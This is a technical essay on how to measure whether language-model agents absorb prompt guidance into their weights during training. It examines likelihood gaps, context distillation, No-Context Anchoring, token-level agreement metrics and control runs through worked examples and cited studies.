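Even a well-averaged likelihood gap covers only the exact texts in the scored set. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. If "computer" is the listed answer, a model may put much of its probability on "PC", which is equally correct but isn't counted. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this lost probability as the total for all synonyms minus that of the listed wording. The loss cannot change which answer ranks first if the top answer leads the next by more than the total probability of unlisted strings. It can still affect the likelihood gap in that case, because the gap depends on the size of the probabilities rather than their order.

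Holtzman and colleagues correct for the problem by weighing each answer against how probable it already is in that kind of task. The likelihood gap includes a similar correction. If a wording is equally rare with and without the guidance, the subtraction cancels its rarity. Let F be the set of all responses that follow the guidance in a given way. The gap for one such response y is then

gap = ln [P(F | x, c) / P(F | x)] + ln [P(y | F, x, c) / P(y | F, x)]

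where the first term measures behaviour and the second measures wording. Suppose that after training the agent follows the rule 90% of the time under either prompt. With the rule present, it uses the scored wording in half of those cases, and without it in one case in twenty. The behaviour term is zero, but the gap is still ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Training could also close the wording term first, so that the gap narrows while the agent follows the rule no more often than before.

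For short commands, an evaluator can often avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the commands that follow the rule. If the rule is to look in the cabinets first, opening cabinet 1 should count as much as opening cabinet 2. The problem is worst in full-response scoring, because nobody can list every acceptable way to write 200 tokens of reasoning.

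## When the gap narrows because the model responds less to the guidance

The likelihood gap can narrow because unguided NLL falls or because guided NLL rises. Only a fall in unguided NLL suggests that the model has absorbed the guidance into its weights.

The gap for the command "open cabinet 2" fell by 64% when training raised only the unguided probabilities. Suppose training instead leaves those probabilities unchanged and lowers the guided probabilities of the three tokens from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.64, 0.36 and 0.5. The whole command now has a probability of 0.115 with the rule and still 0.06 without it, so the gap again falls by 64%. But the agent has absorbed nothing, because it behaves the same without the rule as it did before training. It has only become less responsive to the rule, and when given it is about a third as likely to open the cabinet as before.

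| Case (nats per token) | Guided NLL | Unguided NLL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Only the unguided probabilities rise | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Only the guided probabilities fall | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Guided and unguided probabilities both fall | 0.80 | 1.17 | 0.37 |

An evaluator should therefore publish both NLLs at every checkpoint. A reader can then work out how much of the narrowing came from the unguided side:

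unguided share = fall in unguided NLL / fall in the gap

The share is 100% when only the unguided probabilities rise and 0% when only the guided ones fall. It is above 100% if the guided probabilities also rise, as they might if the model simply got better at the task. The share can't be calculated from the 38.3% fall that Shi and colleagues report. The agent in that short experiment did still respond to its rules, since restoring them to the prompt raised its success rate from 23.0% to 34.4%.

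Success rates allow a similar check. *SKILLC* measures success with and without skills in the prompt over one training run of 180 steps. The two success rates converged after about 100 to 120 steps, and unguided success stayed high until the end. The paper takes this as evidence that the agent was not "merely learning to suppress skill usage". That is a fair inference, because if the agent had only stopped using its skills, the gap would have closed through a drop in guided success.

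### Drift away from the frozen responses

The last row of the table shows what can happen when the scored responses come from an early checkpoint. Suppose the agent learns that searching the countertop first is quicker. It then opens cabinets less often under either prompt, and the probability of "open cabinet 2" falls from 0.36 to 0.09 with the rule and from 0.06 to 0.03 without it. The gap narrows by 39%, about as much as in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. However, both NLLs have risen, and the unguided share is minus 100%.

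*Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) describes the same drift as a problem for training. As a model changes, a fixed set of successful examples fits it less and less well, and the model may come to assign almost no probability to some of their tokens. To address this, the paper takes successful examples from the current model instead.

A rise in guided NLL on frozen responses can therefore mean either that the model responds less to the guidance or that it follows the guidance in a way the old responses don't represent. Measuring the gap on fresh guided responses can distinguish the two cases. In the earlier drawer example, the gap on frozen responses fell to zero even though the rule had become more effective. The average gap on fresh responses would be 1.76 nats.

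### Fine-tuning can weaken the response to a prompt

Models sometimes respond less to their prompts after training. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on recorded runs of household, science and shopping tasks, always with the full task description in the prompt. They then replaced the description with one from another task, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and checked whether the model changed its next action. They chose replacements that made the recorded action wrong. For example, if the recorded action selected a blue product, the new task might ask for a red one.

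On ALFWorld, the household benchmark, Ministral-8B repeated the old action in 6.0% of its responses before fine-tuning and 55.0% after 800 training steps. The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, though often by much less. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.6% to 14.3% on ALFWorld and from 7.4% to 12.0% on the shopping tasks.

Internalisation cannot explain this, because the replacement tasks were not in the original training data, so the model could not have absorbed them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the history and the current observation often predict the recorded action well enough for a model to fit the examples without using the task. They also found that, as training went on, models paid less attention to the words of the task and more to the current observation. Attention is the weight the network gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. This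 shift in attention is weaker evidence than the swap, since later tokens can carry information about the task.

Training on examples that restate the task before each action did not fix the problem. One model trained this way wrote that two phones belonged in the safe and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Liu and colleagues' remedy uses a measure closely related to the likelihood gap. They divide the NLL of a recorded response under a similar but wrong task by its NLL under the right one, and penalise the model whenever this ratio falls below its value at the start of training. Average success on held-out kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues therefore train against the kind of narrowing that Shi and colleagues welcome. Both can be right, because a task description changes between episodes and has to keep its influence, while a fixed rule can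 safely become redundant.

The swap could also test whether an agent still responds to guidance. If an evaluator replaces "look in the cabinets first" with "look in the drawers first", an agent that has absorbed the old rule but still responds to its prompt should go to the drawers, while an agent that no longer responds to its prompt will go wherever it went before.

Even training on a single fixed instruction can make its wording matter less. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then tested them with paraphrased instructions. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning cut the spread of scores across paraphrases by roughly 54% to 71%. At 8 billion parameters, where the spread was already small, it did not change reliably. Less sensitivity to wording is usually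 welcome, but it means a prompt can lose influence through ordinary training that was not designed to internalise guidance.

### Putting the guidance back after training

One might expect that restoring the guidance would have no effect on a model that has absorbed it. Wang and colleagues tested this in 14 configurations, using six models and three kinds of task: answering questions under a system prompt, playing small grid games with written hints, and solving maths problems with general advice. They trained the models with on-policy context distillation, a method from Ye and colleagues in which an unguided student learns from a guided teacher. In most configurations, the teacher and student started as the same model. Wang and colleagues then tested each student with and without the guidance and averaged the results over the last three checkpoints.

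They define harm as the probability that the student answers wrongly with the guidance, given that it answers correctly without it. Accuracy alone can hide this harm. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, restoring the system prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 58.9% to 63.8%, but harm was 11.8%. The prompt corrected wrong answers on 11.9% of all questions and made correct answers wrong on 7.0%.

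Wang and colleagues sort the 14 configurations into three groups by how restoring the guidance affected accuracy. They count eight as substantially harmed. In others, the guidance still helped, which they take as a sign of incomplete internalisation, and in the rest it made little difference. The boundaries between the groups are loose. Seven of the eight harmed configurations lost between 1.1 and 18.2 percentage points, but the eighth, a maths configuration, lost only 0.1, less than the 0.3-point loss on another task that they count as little difference.

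The table below gives five of the configurations. Each pair of figures is the percentage of correct answers or games won, first without guidance and then with it. MedMCQA and Safety (a test of recognising harmful content) use system prompts. Sokoban and FrozenLake are the grid games. Wang and colleagues propose No-Context Anchoring (NCA) as an addition to the training.

| Student and task | Before training | After distillation | Harm | With NCA | Harm with NCA |
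|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MedMCQA | 60.0 / 73.2 | 74.8 / 65.3 | 15.7 | 74.7 / 75.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safety | 60.8 / 74.1 | 73.8 / 77.5 | 4.8 | 74.4 / 74.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 5.5 / 43.0 | 51.8 / 40.6 | 22.1 | 51.3 / 50.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Sokoban | 27.3 / 27.3 | 51.0 / 32.8 | 35.7 | 52.6 / 53.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake | 0.0 / 10.9 | 73.4 / 86.5 | 5.6 | 74.5 / 70.1 | 13.3 |

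On the medical questions, the prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's score by 13.2 points before training and lowered it by 9.5 points afterwards. By the usual standard of unguided performance, the training had worked very well, since the student did slightly better without the prompt than the original model had done with it. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the training objective, which constrains only what the student does without guidance and does nothing to preserve how it uses guidance.

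The harm figures for games and maths may partly reflect random sampling. Wang and colleagues sampled those answers at random, whereas for the system-prompt tasks they always took the most probable token. If a student solves a problem 80% of the time under either prompt, one sampled answer in five will be wrong with the guidance even when the answer without it was right. Harm for that problem is then 20%, although the guidance has no effect. This could explain much of the 15.9% harm in the maths configuration that lost only 0.1 points. Measuring how often two unguided runs disagree would give the right baseline. Random disagreement cannot explain the large drops in win rate, however, and the medical results do not depend on sampling. All the experiments used a single training seed, so the smaller differences may not appear again with another seed.

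#### When a harness gets in the way

A similar effect appears with guidance that changes from question to question. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) studies programs, called harnesses, that control what a model reads at each stage of a task. One harness finds similar past cases, has the model draft an answer, and then shows it more cases that agree or disagree with the draft. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give the same probabilities without the harness as it gave with the harness's output in its prompt.

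Before training, the harness raised accuracy at naming types of chemical reaction from 30.1% to 79.0%. After training, the model scored 90.8% alone and 83.6% with the harness. On predicting criminal charges, it scored 69.5 out of 100 alone and 68.4 with the harness, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrongly added charges. With a different harness for maths, the scores were 69.5% alone and 69.1% with it. Zhao and colleagues report each method's best score during training, so a difference of about one point means little, but the seven-point drop on chemistry is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues applied the same training method to the chemistry task and measured harm of 10.8%.

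One legal case shows how the interference can happen. A man with heart disease died after a fight at a restaurant, and the correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the harness, the trained model weighed that charge against intentional injury and named both, which earned partial credit. With the harness, it received five similar cases, all involving intentional injury. It also received cases meant to challenge its draft, but these concerned crimes such as trespass, theft and murder, and none mentioned negligent homicide. The model dropped the correct charge and scored zero.

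The model had learned to compare cases, but its weights could not contain the particular cases the harness would retrieve. Those cases contained new information, which in this instance was misleading. A nonzero gap for a harness that retrieves cases therefore does not prove that internalisation failed, because the model should respond to evidence it has not seen before.

### Matching the teacher and context invariance

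Besides context invariance, Wang and colleagues require that the unguided student behave like the guided teacher. T is the guided teacher's distribution over responses, and G and U are again the student's distributions with and without guidance. The unguided student matches the teacher when KL(U ‖ T) is small, and the student is context-invariant when U and G are close.

A small gap on fresh guided responses is evidence that the model is context-invariant, but it is little evidence that the model matches the teacher, because T does not appear in KL(G ‖ U). Evidence of a match has to involve the teacher's outputs, for example a drop in the unguided NLL of responses the teacher wrote.

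Training the student to match the teacher under both prompts would meet both requirements if the match were perfect, but an approximate match can still fail badly. Suppose the teacher opens a drawer half the time and a cabinet half the time. The student opens the drawer 99% of the time without guidance and the cabinet 99% of the time with it. Each of the student's distributions is 0.64 nats from the teacher's, but they are 4.50 nats from each other. When Wang and colleagues tried this kind of training with Llama-3.1-8B on the medical questions, guided accuracy fell to about 66% by step 10 before recovering.

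No-Context Anchoring instead compares the student's two distributions directly. Its loss is

KL(U ‖ T) + β KL(U_fixed ‖ G)

where β sets the strength of the second term (0.5 in most configurations). The label "fixed" means that the second term treats the current unguided distribution as a constant, so that it changes the weights only through the guided one. It adds one pass through the network per training step. NCA reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, and average harm fell by 7.2 points, from about 13.9% to 6.7%. A third of that average reduction came from one configuration, Qwen3-1.7B on Sokoban.

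NCA brings the two distributions together by moving the guided one. This helped where the guidance had become harmful, raising the guided win rate of Qwen3-1.7B on Sokoban from 32.8% to 53.6%. But it could also lower guided performance where the guidance was still useful. On FrozenLake, the same student won 86.5% of games with the hints after ordinary distillation but only 70.1% after NCA, while its unguided win rate rose by just 1.1 points. For Llama-3.2-3B on the Safety test, the 3.7-point gap between guided and unguided accuracy closed, but 3.1 of those points came from a drop in guided accuracy. The harm rate also fell in that configuration, so it can fall even when a model makes less use of good advice.

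#### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked at hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. They had Qwen3-4B respond to 16 random Sokoban positions without the hints, then fed each response back to it with and without the hints. This is teacher forcing again, but they compared hidden states instead of probabilities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

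In the original model, the hidden states with and without hints diverged increasingly from the middle layers onwards. Although ordinary distillation reduced this difference, it did not remove it, and the hints now lowered the win rate from 51.8% to 40.6%. After NCA, similarity stayed above about 0.997 in every layer. Similar hidden states show that the hints have little effect, but they do not show what the model has learned. The evidence of learning is the unguided win rate, which rose from 5.5% to 51.3% with NCA.

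The two parts of the NCA loss also came into conflict. Wang and colleagues compared the directions in which each part would change the weights. These directions were nearly unrelated after ordinary distillation, but mostly opposed after training with NCA. Matching the teacher more closely would therefore have tended to undo some context invariance, and vice versa. The case study covers only one model and one game.

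### How small a divergence has to be

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any event's probability to the square root of half the divergence. For long responses, this limit is tight only if the average gap per token is very small. For example, it guarantees a change of at most 10 percentage points in a 500-token response only if the gap averages no more than 0.00004 nats per token.

When researchers compare two models, the log-probabilities of a whole response often differ by well over 2 nats, the difference at which the limit reaches 100 points. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the log-probability of a response was higher under the trained model than under a fixed reference model by an average of 6.0 nats with one training method and 19.2 with another. Those figures compare models, not guided and unguided prompts, but they show how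 quickly small differences per token add up. Wang and colleagues suspect a similar build-up in their own results. On the Safety test, larger students wrote longer responses, averaging 97 tokens for the largest and 80 for the smallest, and were harmed more.

A large divergence may reflect only a change in wording, while a small one can accompany a large change in behaviour. Qwen3-1.7B's Sokoban win rate fell from 51.0% to 32.8%, which requires a divergence of only about 0.07 nats per game. If the agent wrote 500 tokens in a game, that could be as little as 0.00014 nats per token. An evaluator would probably treat such a gap as zero and miss the 18-point drop.

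The inequality also has conditions that a published gap may not meet:

- It needs a true divergence, which a gap on frozen responses is not.
- It needs every possible token. Wang and colleagues calculated their divergences from the 256 most probable tokens at each position, which is a practical approximation for training but does not give a strict guarantee.
- Averaged over tasks, it limits only the average change. An average of 0.02 nats over 100 tasks could consist of 2 nats on one task and zero on the others, and the guidance could then completely change what the agent does on that one task.

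## Checking whether training moves tokens in the direction of the guidance

A narrowing gap does not show that training raised the probability of the same tokens as the guidance does. To test this, Yu and colleagues take an early checkpoint and measure how much a piece of guidance raises the log-probability of each token in a recorded action. They pick the token with the largest increase, then check whether later training makes it more probable when the prompt contains no guidance.

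The guidance consists of short procedures called Procedural Atoms, each with an intent, conditions for use, steps and, optionally, mistakes to avoid. For example, an Atom for cleaning an object applies when the agent is holding the object, and requires going to the cleaning facility before trying to clean. The agent writes the Atoms from its own successful attempts. During training, it acts without them and learns from both task rewards and a slowly updated copy of itself that has the Atoms in its prompt.

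### The two metrics

Let c be one or more Atoms and x the rest of the prompt, including the history. For each token j of the recorded action, teacher forcing gives two differences:

g_j = log P_earlier(token j | x, c, earlier tokens) − log P_earlier(token j | x, earlier tokens)

d_j = log P_later(token j | x, earlier tokens) − log P_earlier(token j | x, earlier tokens)

Here P_earlier and P_later are the model's probabilities at the two checkpoints. The guidance effect g_j is the likelihood gap for a single token at the earlier checkpoint. The training change d_j is the fall in that token's unguided NLL.

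Maximum-token support change takes the largest d_j in each action, converts it to a percentage change in probability and averages over actions:

S_max = average of 100 × (exp(max d_j) − 1)

The 1 belongs outside the exponential, because exp(d_j) is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. With the 1 inside, a token whose probability did not change would score 37%. The lowest published value, 5.8%, would then mean that even the most-improved tokens lost 84% of their probability on average.

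Guidance-direction agreement uses the token with the largest g_j, here called j*. An action counts as agreeing if g and d have the same sign at that token:

D = 100 × (actions with g_j* × d_j* > 0) / (actions with g_j* ≠ 0)

The largest guidance effect in an action is usually positive, so agreement usually means that training raised the probability, measured without the Atom in the prompt, of the token whose probability the Atom raises most.

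The earlier command "open cabinet 2" shows how the metrics can differ. In the first case below, training raises the unguided probabilities of "open" and "cabinet" as before. In the second, training raises the probability of "open" by the same amount but lowers that of "cabinet" from 0.2 to 0.15.

| Token | Guidance effect g | Training change d, first case | Training change d, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
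| open | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| cabinet | 1.39 | 0.92 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule favours "cabinet" most, so only the first case counts as agreement. Maximum-token support change is 150% in the first case and still 25% in the second, even though the whole command became slightly less probable in the second.

The agreement test has two advantages over an average gap. It measures only how training changes the unguided probabilities, so a model can't pass just by responding less to its guidance. It also scores each Atom separately, so the token that matters isn't lost in an average over many routine ones.

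Single tokens are worth examining because a small fraction of them can account for the performance gained in training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reward training, on answers to competition maths problems. The probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of token positions with one training recipe and more than 98% with another. But replacing a small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices brought its performance down to the original level.

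### Agreement in the two Qwen models

Yu and colleagues applied the test to Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which they trained on a mixture of household, science, shopping and tool-use tasks. GPT-5.5 selected pairs of Atoms that applied to a recorded action. The action came either from a different attempt at the task that had produced the Atoms (same-task cases) or from a different task (cross-task cases). The analysis covers 175 same-task and 144 cross-task cases for the smaller model, and 173 and 149 for the larger one.

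The table gives both metrics as percentages, for training steps 0 to 10 and 50 to 60. The last three columns give agreement with each Atom alone and with both together in the prompt.

| Model and steps | History | Maximum-token support change | First Atom | Second Atom | Both Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 0–10 | same task | 36.9 | 68.4 | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| 4B, 0–10 | cross-task | 16.9 | 70.8 | 72.9 | 75.0 |
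| 4B, 50–60 | same task | 21.2 | 52.7 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| 4B, 50–60 | cross-task | 5.8 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 44.2 |
| 9B, 0–10 | same task | 45.2 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 54.4 |
| 9B, 0–10 | cross-task | 25.9 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 61.9 |
| 9B, 50–60 | same task | 38.1 | 70.5 | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| 9B, 50–60 | cross-task | 8.1 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 70.5 |

Yu and colleagues write that agreement is "consistently observed", citing 75.0% for the smaller model early in training and 70.5% for the larger model later. But the smaller model's late cross-task figures, 44% to 47%, are no better than chance. With about 150 actions, the standard error is roughly 4 percentage points, and more if several actions come from the same task. Eight of the 24 agreement rates lie between 44% and 57%, too close to 50% to distinguish from chance.

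Agreement falls between the two periods for the smaller model and rises for the larger one. The fall could mean that training had stopped moving the guidance into the weights. It could also mean that the smaller model had absorbed most of the guidance by step 50, leaving only small guidance effects to test against. The size of g at step 50 would help distinguish these explanations, but the table contains only agreement rates.

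The results also give little evidence that the models absorbed combinations of Atoms. Agreement with both Atoms together is higher than with either one alone in only two of the eight rows, and lower than with either in three.

### Picking the most-improved token

Maximum-token support change is positive in all eight rows, but it would be positive even if training had moved the tokens at random. If each token in a ten-token action is equally likely to gain or lose 0.1 nats of log-probability, the average change is zero in expectation, but the chance that all ten fall is only 1 in 1,024. The largest change is therefore almost always a 10.5% rise in probability. If the changes instead follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the expected maximum is a rise of about 37%, the same as the smaller model's first figure.

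Longer actions contain more candidate tokens for the metric, so groups with different action lengths are hard to compare. A few rare tokens can also dominate the average. If one token's probability rises from 1% to 10%, that 900% increase adds 9 percentage points to the average over 100 actions.

Even a real increase would not show absorption, because the calculation does not use the probabilities with Atoms in the prompt. Agreement avoids this problem because the token is chosen before the later checkpoint is examined, and the result can be below 50%.

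### Why 50% is not a safe baseline

Fifty per cent is probably too low a baseline for agreement. A good Atom favours actions that work, and so does reward training, so training would tend to make the tokens that the Atom favours more likely even without absorption. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* shows that an ideal training signal would favour a token exactly when choosing it raises the model's chance of success.

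Suppose that 80% of the tokens the Atoms favour most are good choices. Suppose also that reward training, without using the Atoms, raises the probability of 80% of the good tokens and lowers the probability of 80% of the bad ones. Training would then move 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of these tokens in the direction the Atoms favour, which is close to the smaller model's early same-task results. GPT-5.5 also selected actions that the Atoms supported, which probably increased the share of good choices.

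Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that imitating a teacher can change a model's weights in exactly the same direction as training on a reward. Their proof covers a single prompt with a right-or-wrong reward, and an ideal teacher that multiplies the model's probability of every correct response by the same factor. If adding guidance turned the model into such a teacher, perfect agreement between the two directions would not be evidence that the guidance had contributed anything.

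Real guidance is less reliable. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined reward training with a teacher that had the correct answer in its prompt, and compared the weight changes that the two signals produced at each token. The signals conflicted at about 40% of positions and did not conflict at the other 60% or so. The 60% figure is not a baseline for Yu and colleagues' test, because it covers all tokens and they look only at the token an Atom favours most, but it does show that 50% is not a safe default.

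The true baseline could also be lower than 50%. When Adhinarta and colleagues used reference solutions as guidance for Qwen3 models on maths problems, all 24 training variants pointed slightly away from the direction that would raise reward on new problems, with cosine similarities between −0.07 and −0.21.

Reward training can even make correct responses less probable. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) uses the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where the probability of a correct answer falls or barely rises under training such as GRPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that this happens often in agents that use tools. It can occur when a failed attempt resembles a successful one inside the network, so that lowering the probability of the failed attempt also lowers that of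 the successful one. If reward training alone gave 35% agreement, the smaller model's 44% to 47% could be evidence that it absorbed the guidance.

Yu and colleagues publish agreement rates only for the models trained with Atoms. They also trained both models with GRPO alone under the same setup, so they could have measured the baseline without further training by scoring the GRPO-only models on the same actions.

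This comparison is especially important because the reward signal is much stronger than the Atom signal, which Yu and colleagues weight at only 0.001. A token that the Atoms make six times as probable gets a signal of about 0.0018, while a token in the only successful attempt out of four gets 1.73. The Atoms may still matter, since models trained with them scored on average 15.1 points higher than models trained with GRPO alone at the smaller size and 7.4 points higher at the larger, though with only one random seed. But we can't tell from a difference in task scores how much of the agreement came from the Atoms.

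An earlier study left out a baseline of this kind. It compared the changes inside a network when its prompt contained worked examples with the changes after fine-tuning on the same examples, and took the similarity as evidence that models learn from a prompt by a process like training. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with untrained networks, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt. On one of the two measures, the untrained networks scored at least as high as the trained ones on four of five datasets.

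### The shared starting point

The guidance effect and the training change also both subtract the token's unguided log-probability at the earlier checkpoint. If that log-probability happens to be unusually low, both differences are larger, which makes them more likely to agree.

Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, describe this problem in medical research, where it is called mathematical coupling. For example, if two measurements are independent and equally variable, the first still has a correlation of −0.71 with the change from the first to the second. In the agreement test, both differences subtract the same log-probability, so the artificial correlation is positive. If all three log-probabilities were independent draws from the same distribution, the signs of g and d would still agree two times in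 three, because they agree whenever the shared log-probability is the highest or lowest of the three.

The real bias should be smaller, because a token's log-probabilities at nearby checkpoints are far from independent. But choosing the token with the largest guidance effect may increase the bias, since it favours tokens whose unguided probability is temporarily low. That probability may rise again in the next few steps whether or not the model absorbs any guidance. Yu and colleagues argue that their choice of token is independent of later changes because it uses only the earlier checkpoint, but they also measure the change from that checkpoint.

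Chiolero and colleagues discuss using a separate measurement for one of the two quantities. Here, an evaluator could calculate the guidance effect at step 48 and the training change from step 50 to step 60, so that the two no longer share a number. Fluctuations that last more than two steps would still affect both.

### Counting signs and measuring sizes

Agreement also doesn't account for the size of each change. A rise of 0.001 nats counts as much as a rise of 1 nat, and after only ten training steps many changes may be very small. An evaluator could instead add up the training changes at the selected tokens and divide by the sum of their guidance effects. In the first cabinet case, this gives 0.92/1.39, or 66%, so training has produced about two thirds of the increase that the rule produced for the word "cabinet". A result of 1% would mean training had hardly moved the favoured tokens,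 even if nearly all of them rose.

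## Separating absorbed guidance from a general gain in capability

Training on rewards makes a model do more of what works, which is also what good guidance recommends. One agent may absorb the rule "look in the cabinets first", while another learns by trial and error that objects are often in cabinets, and both could end up giving every command the same probability. The likelihood gap is calculated from those probabilities alone, so it would be the same for both agents.

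### Two routes to the same model

Many training methods maximise reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the KL divergence from the starting model. This problem has a known solution, which *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses for a model rewarded for following hints. The solution holds for any reward that is R for success and zero for failure. The best possible model multiplies the starting probability of every successful response by exp(R/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. This adds R/β to the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of success, and leaves the proportions among the successful responses unchanged.

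Guidance and reward training can have exactly the same effect on a model. Suppose a rule raises an agent's success rate from 20% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by six, and changes nothing else. Reward training without the rule, with R = 1 and β = 0.56, also multiplies the odds by six. The trained model without guidance then has the same distribution over responses as the original model with it. This fully meets the formal definition of internalisation, even though the rule never appeared in a training prompt. Adhinarta and colleagues proved a similar result about the direction of a weight change, and in this example the end points are also the same.

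The reward alone would also narrow the likelihood gap. If adding the rule back to the prompt still multiplies the odds of success by six, it now raises the success rate from 60% to 90%. The gap for every successful response therefore falls by 63%, from ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 nats before training to ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 nats afterwards.

Some definitions of internalisation ignore how the model acquired the behaviour. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that first write out their intermediate steps and later answer directly. Its definition requires only that the new weights give the same output as the slower procedure on every input, and give it faster. By an analogous standard, both cabinet agents have internalised the rule. But measuring how much guidance moved into the weights means finding out what the guidance caused. That requires comparison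 with a second training run that is identical except that it leaves the guidance out.

### Improvement alone narrows the gap

This can happen without any absorption. Suppose training makes the agent better at the game, and all three tokens of the command "open cabinet 2" become more probable under both prompts.

| | open | cabinet | 2 | NLL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, guided | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
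| Before, unguided | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| After, guided | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| After, unguided | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

The gap falls 64%, from 0.60 to 0.22 nats per token, the same fall as when training raised only the unguided probabilities. Checking whether the guided probabilities dropped would not reveal a problem, because they rose.

The gap narrows because a probability cannot exceed one, and the guided probability nears that limit first. In log-odds, which have no upper limit, the rule's average effect on a token rises from 1.52 to 2.57 in this example, so the agent responds to the rule more strongly than before.

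More generally, if guidance adds a constant δ to the log-odds of a token whose unguided probability is p, that token's gap is

gap = δ − ln(1 + p(e^δ − 1))

This is close to δ for a rare token and close to zero for a nearly certain one. The table gives the values for δ = 2.

| Unguided log-odds | Unguided probability | Guided probability | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1.74 |
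| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The guidance has the same effect on the log-odds in every row. When a model improves from the second row to the last, its gap shrinks by 89% even though it has absorbed none of the guidance.

#### Is the shift really constant?

Guo and colleagues provide some evidence for a constant shift. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions and added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", sometimes replacing the professor with a friend or a dog. For each model, they chose 800 pairs of a question and a suggested answer, right or wrong, so that the model's probability of choosing the suggested answer without a hint covered the whole range from 0 to 1. For each pair, they sampled 200 or 500 responses with each hint and without one, and compared how often the model chose the suggested answer.

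The average shift in log-odds hardly changed as the unhinted probability went from 0.1 to 0.9. Guo and colleagues fitted hinted log-odds as a straight line in unhinted log-odds, and the nine slopes lay between 0.916 and 1.094, where a slope of 1 would mean a constant shift. For Qwen 3.5-2B, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds by 2.4 on average. If that shift were constant, the hint would raise an answer's log-probability by 1.71 nats when its unhinted probability was 0.1 and by 0.10 nats when it was 0.9.

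Written rules and skills plausibly behave the same way, but this is an inference. The study tested hints that name an answer, on models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and measured final answers after free reasoning, not single tokens. It also compared different questions under one set of weights, whereas the argument here concerns the same token at different checkpoints. The shift is constant only on average. For the dog hint, its standard deviation across pairs was about 1.2 for Qwen and 1.4 for Gemma, including sampling noise. So the log-odds argument is a reason to expect improvement alone to narrow the gap, but it doesn't determine how much of a particular fall to subtract.

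An evaluator can calculate the guidance effect in log-odds from the same token probabilities. If the likelihood gap shrinks but the log-odds effect does not, a general gain in capability is a likelier explanation than absorbed guidance. However, tokens with probabilities very close to 0 or 1 have extreme log-odds and can dominate an average.

### Control runs and control responses

Each of the following controls tests a different rival explanation, and each has a weakness of its own.

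| Control | Rival explanation it tests | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same training without guidance | Reward alone narrowed the gap | Guidance also brings more successes to learn from |
| Training with irrelevant or random guidance | Any extra text would have done the same | The agent may learn to skip the guidance |
| Scoring correct responses that ignore the guidance | All correct responses became more probable | The guided method may simply be better |
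| Scoring held-out tasks | The agent memorised its training tasks | Absorbed behaviour may not carry over |
| Guidance that sets an arbitrary convention | Reward favoured the same behaviour | Training may absorb useful advice more readily |

#### Training without the guidance

The most important control is a model trained without the guidance, because it measures how far the gap falls without exposure to it. Shi and colleagues trained such a model, and its unguided NLL on the scored responses ended at 0.636, compared with 0.601 for the agent trained with skills.

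A clear difference between two such runs may arise because the model absorbed the guidance into its weights, or because the guidance helped the agent succeed more often and so gave it more successes to learn from. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, 66% of its GRPO groups of eight attempts will contain no success and provide no learning signal. If guidance raises the success rate to 20%, only 17% of groups will contain no success. The guided agent can therefore learn from far more of its groups, and might do better later even if it absorbed none of the advice. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could give the control run extra attempts until it has collected as many successes, or compare the runs at checkpoints where their unguided success rates are equal.

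#### Irrelevant or random guidance

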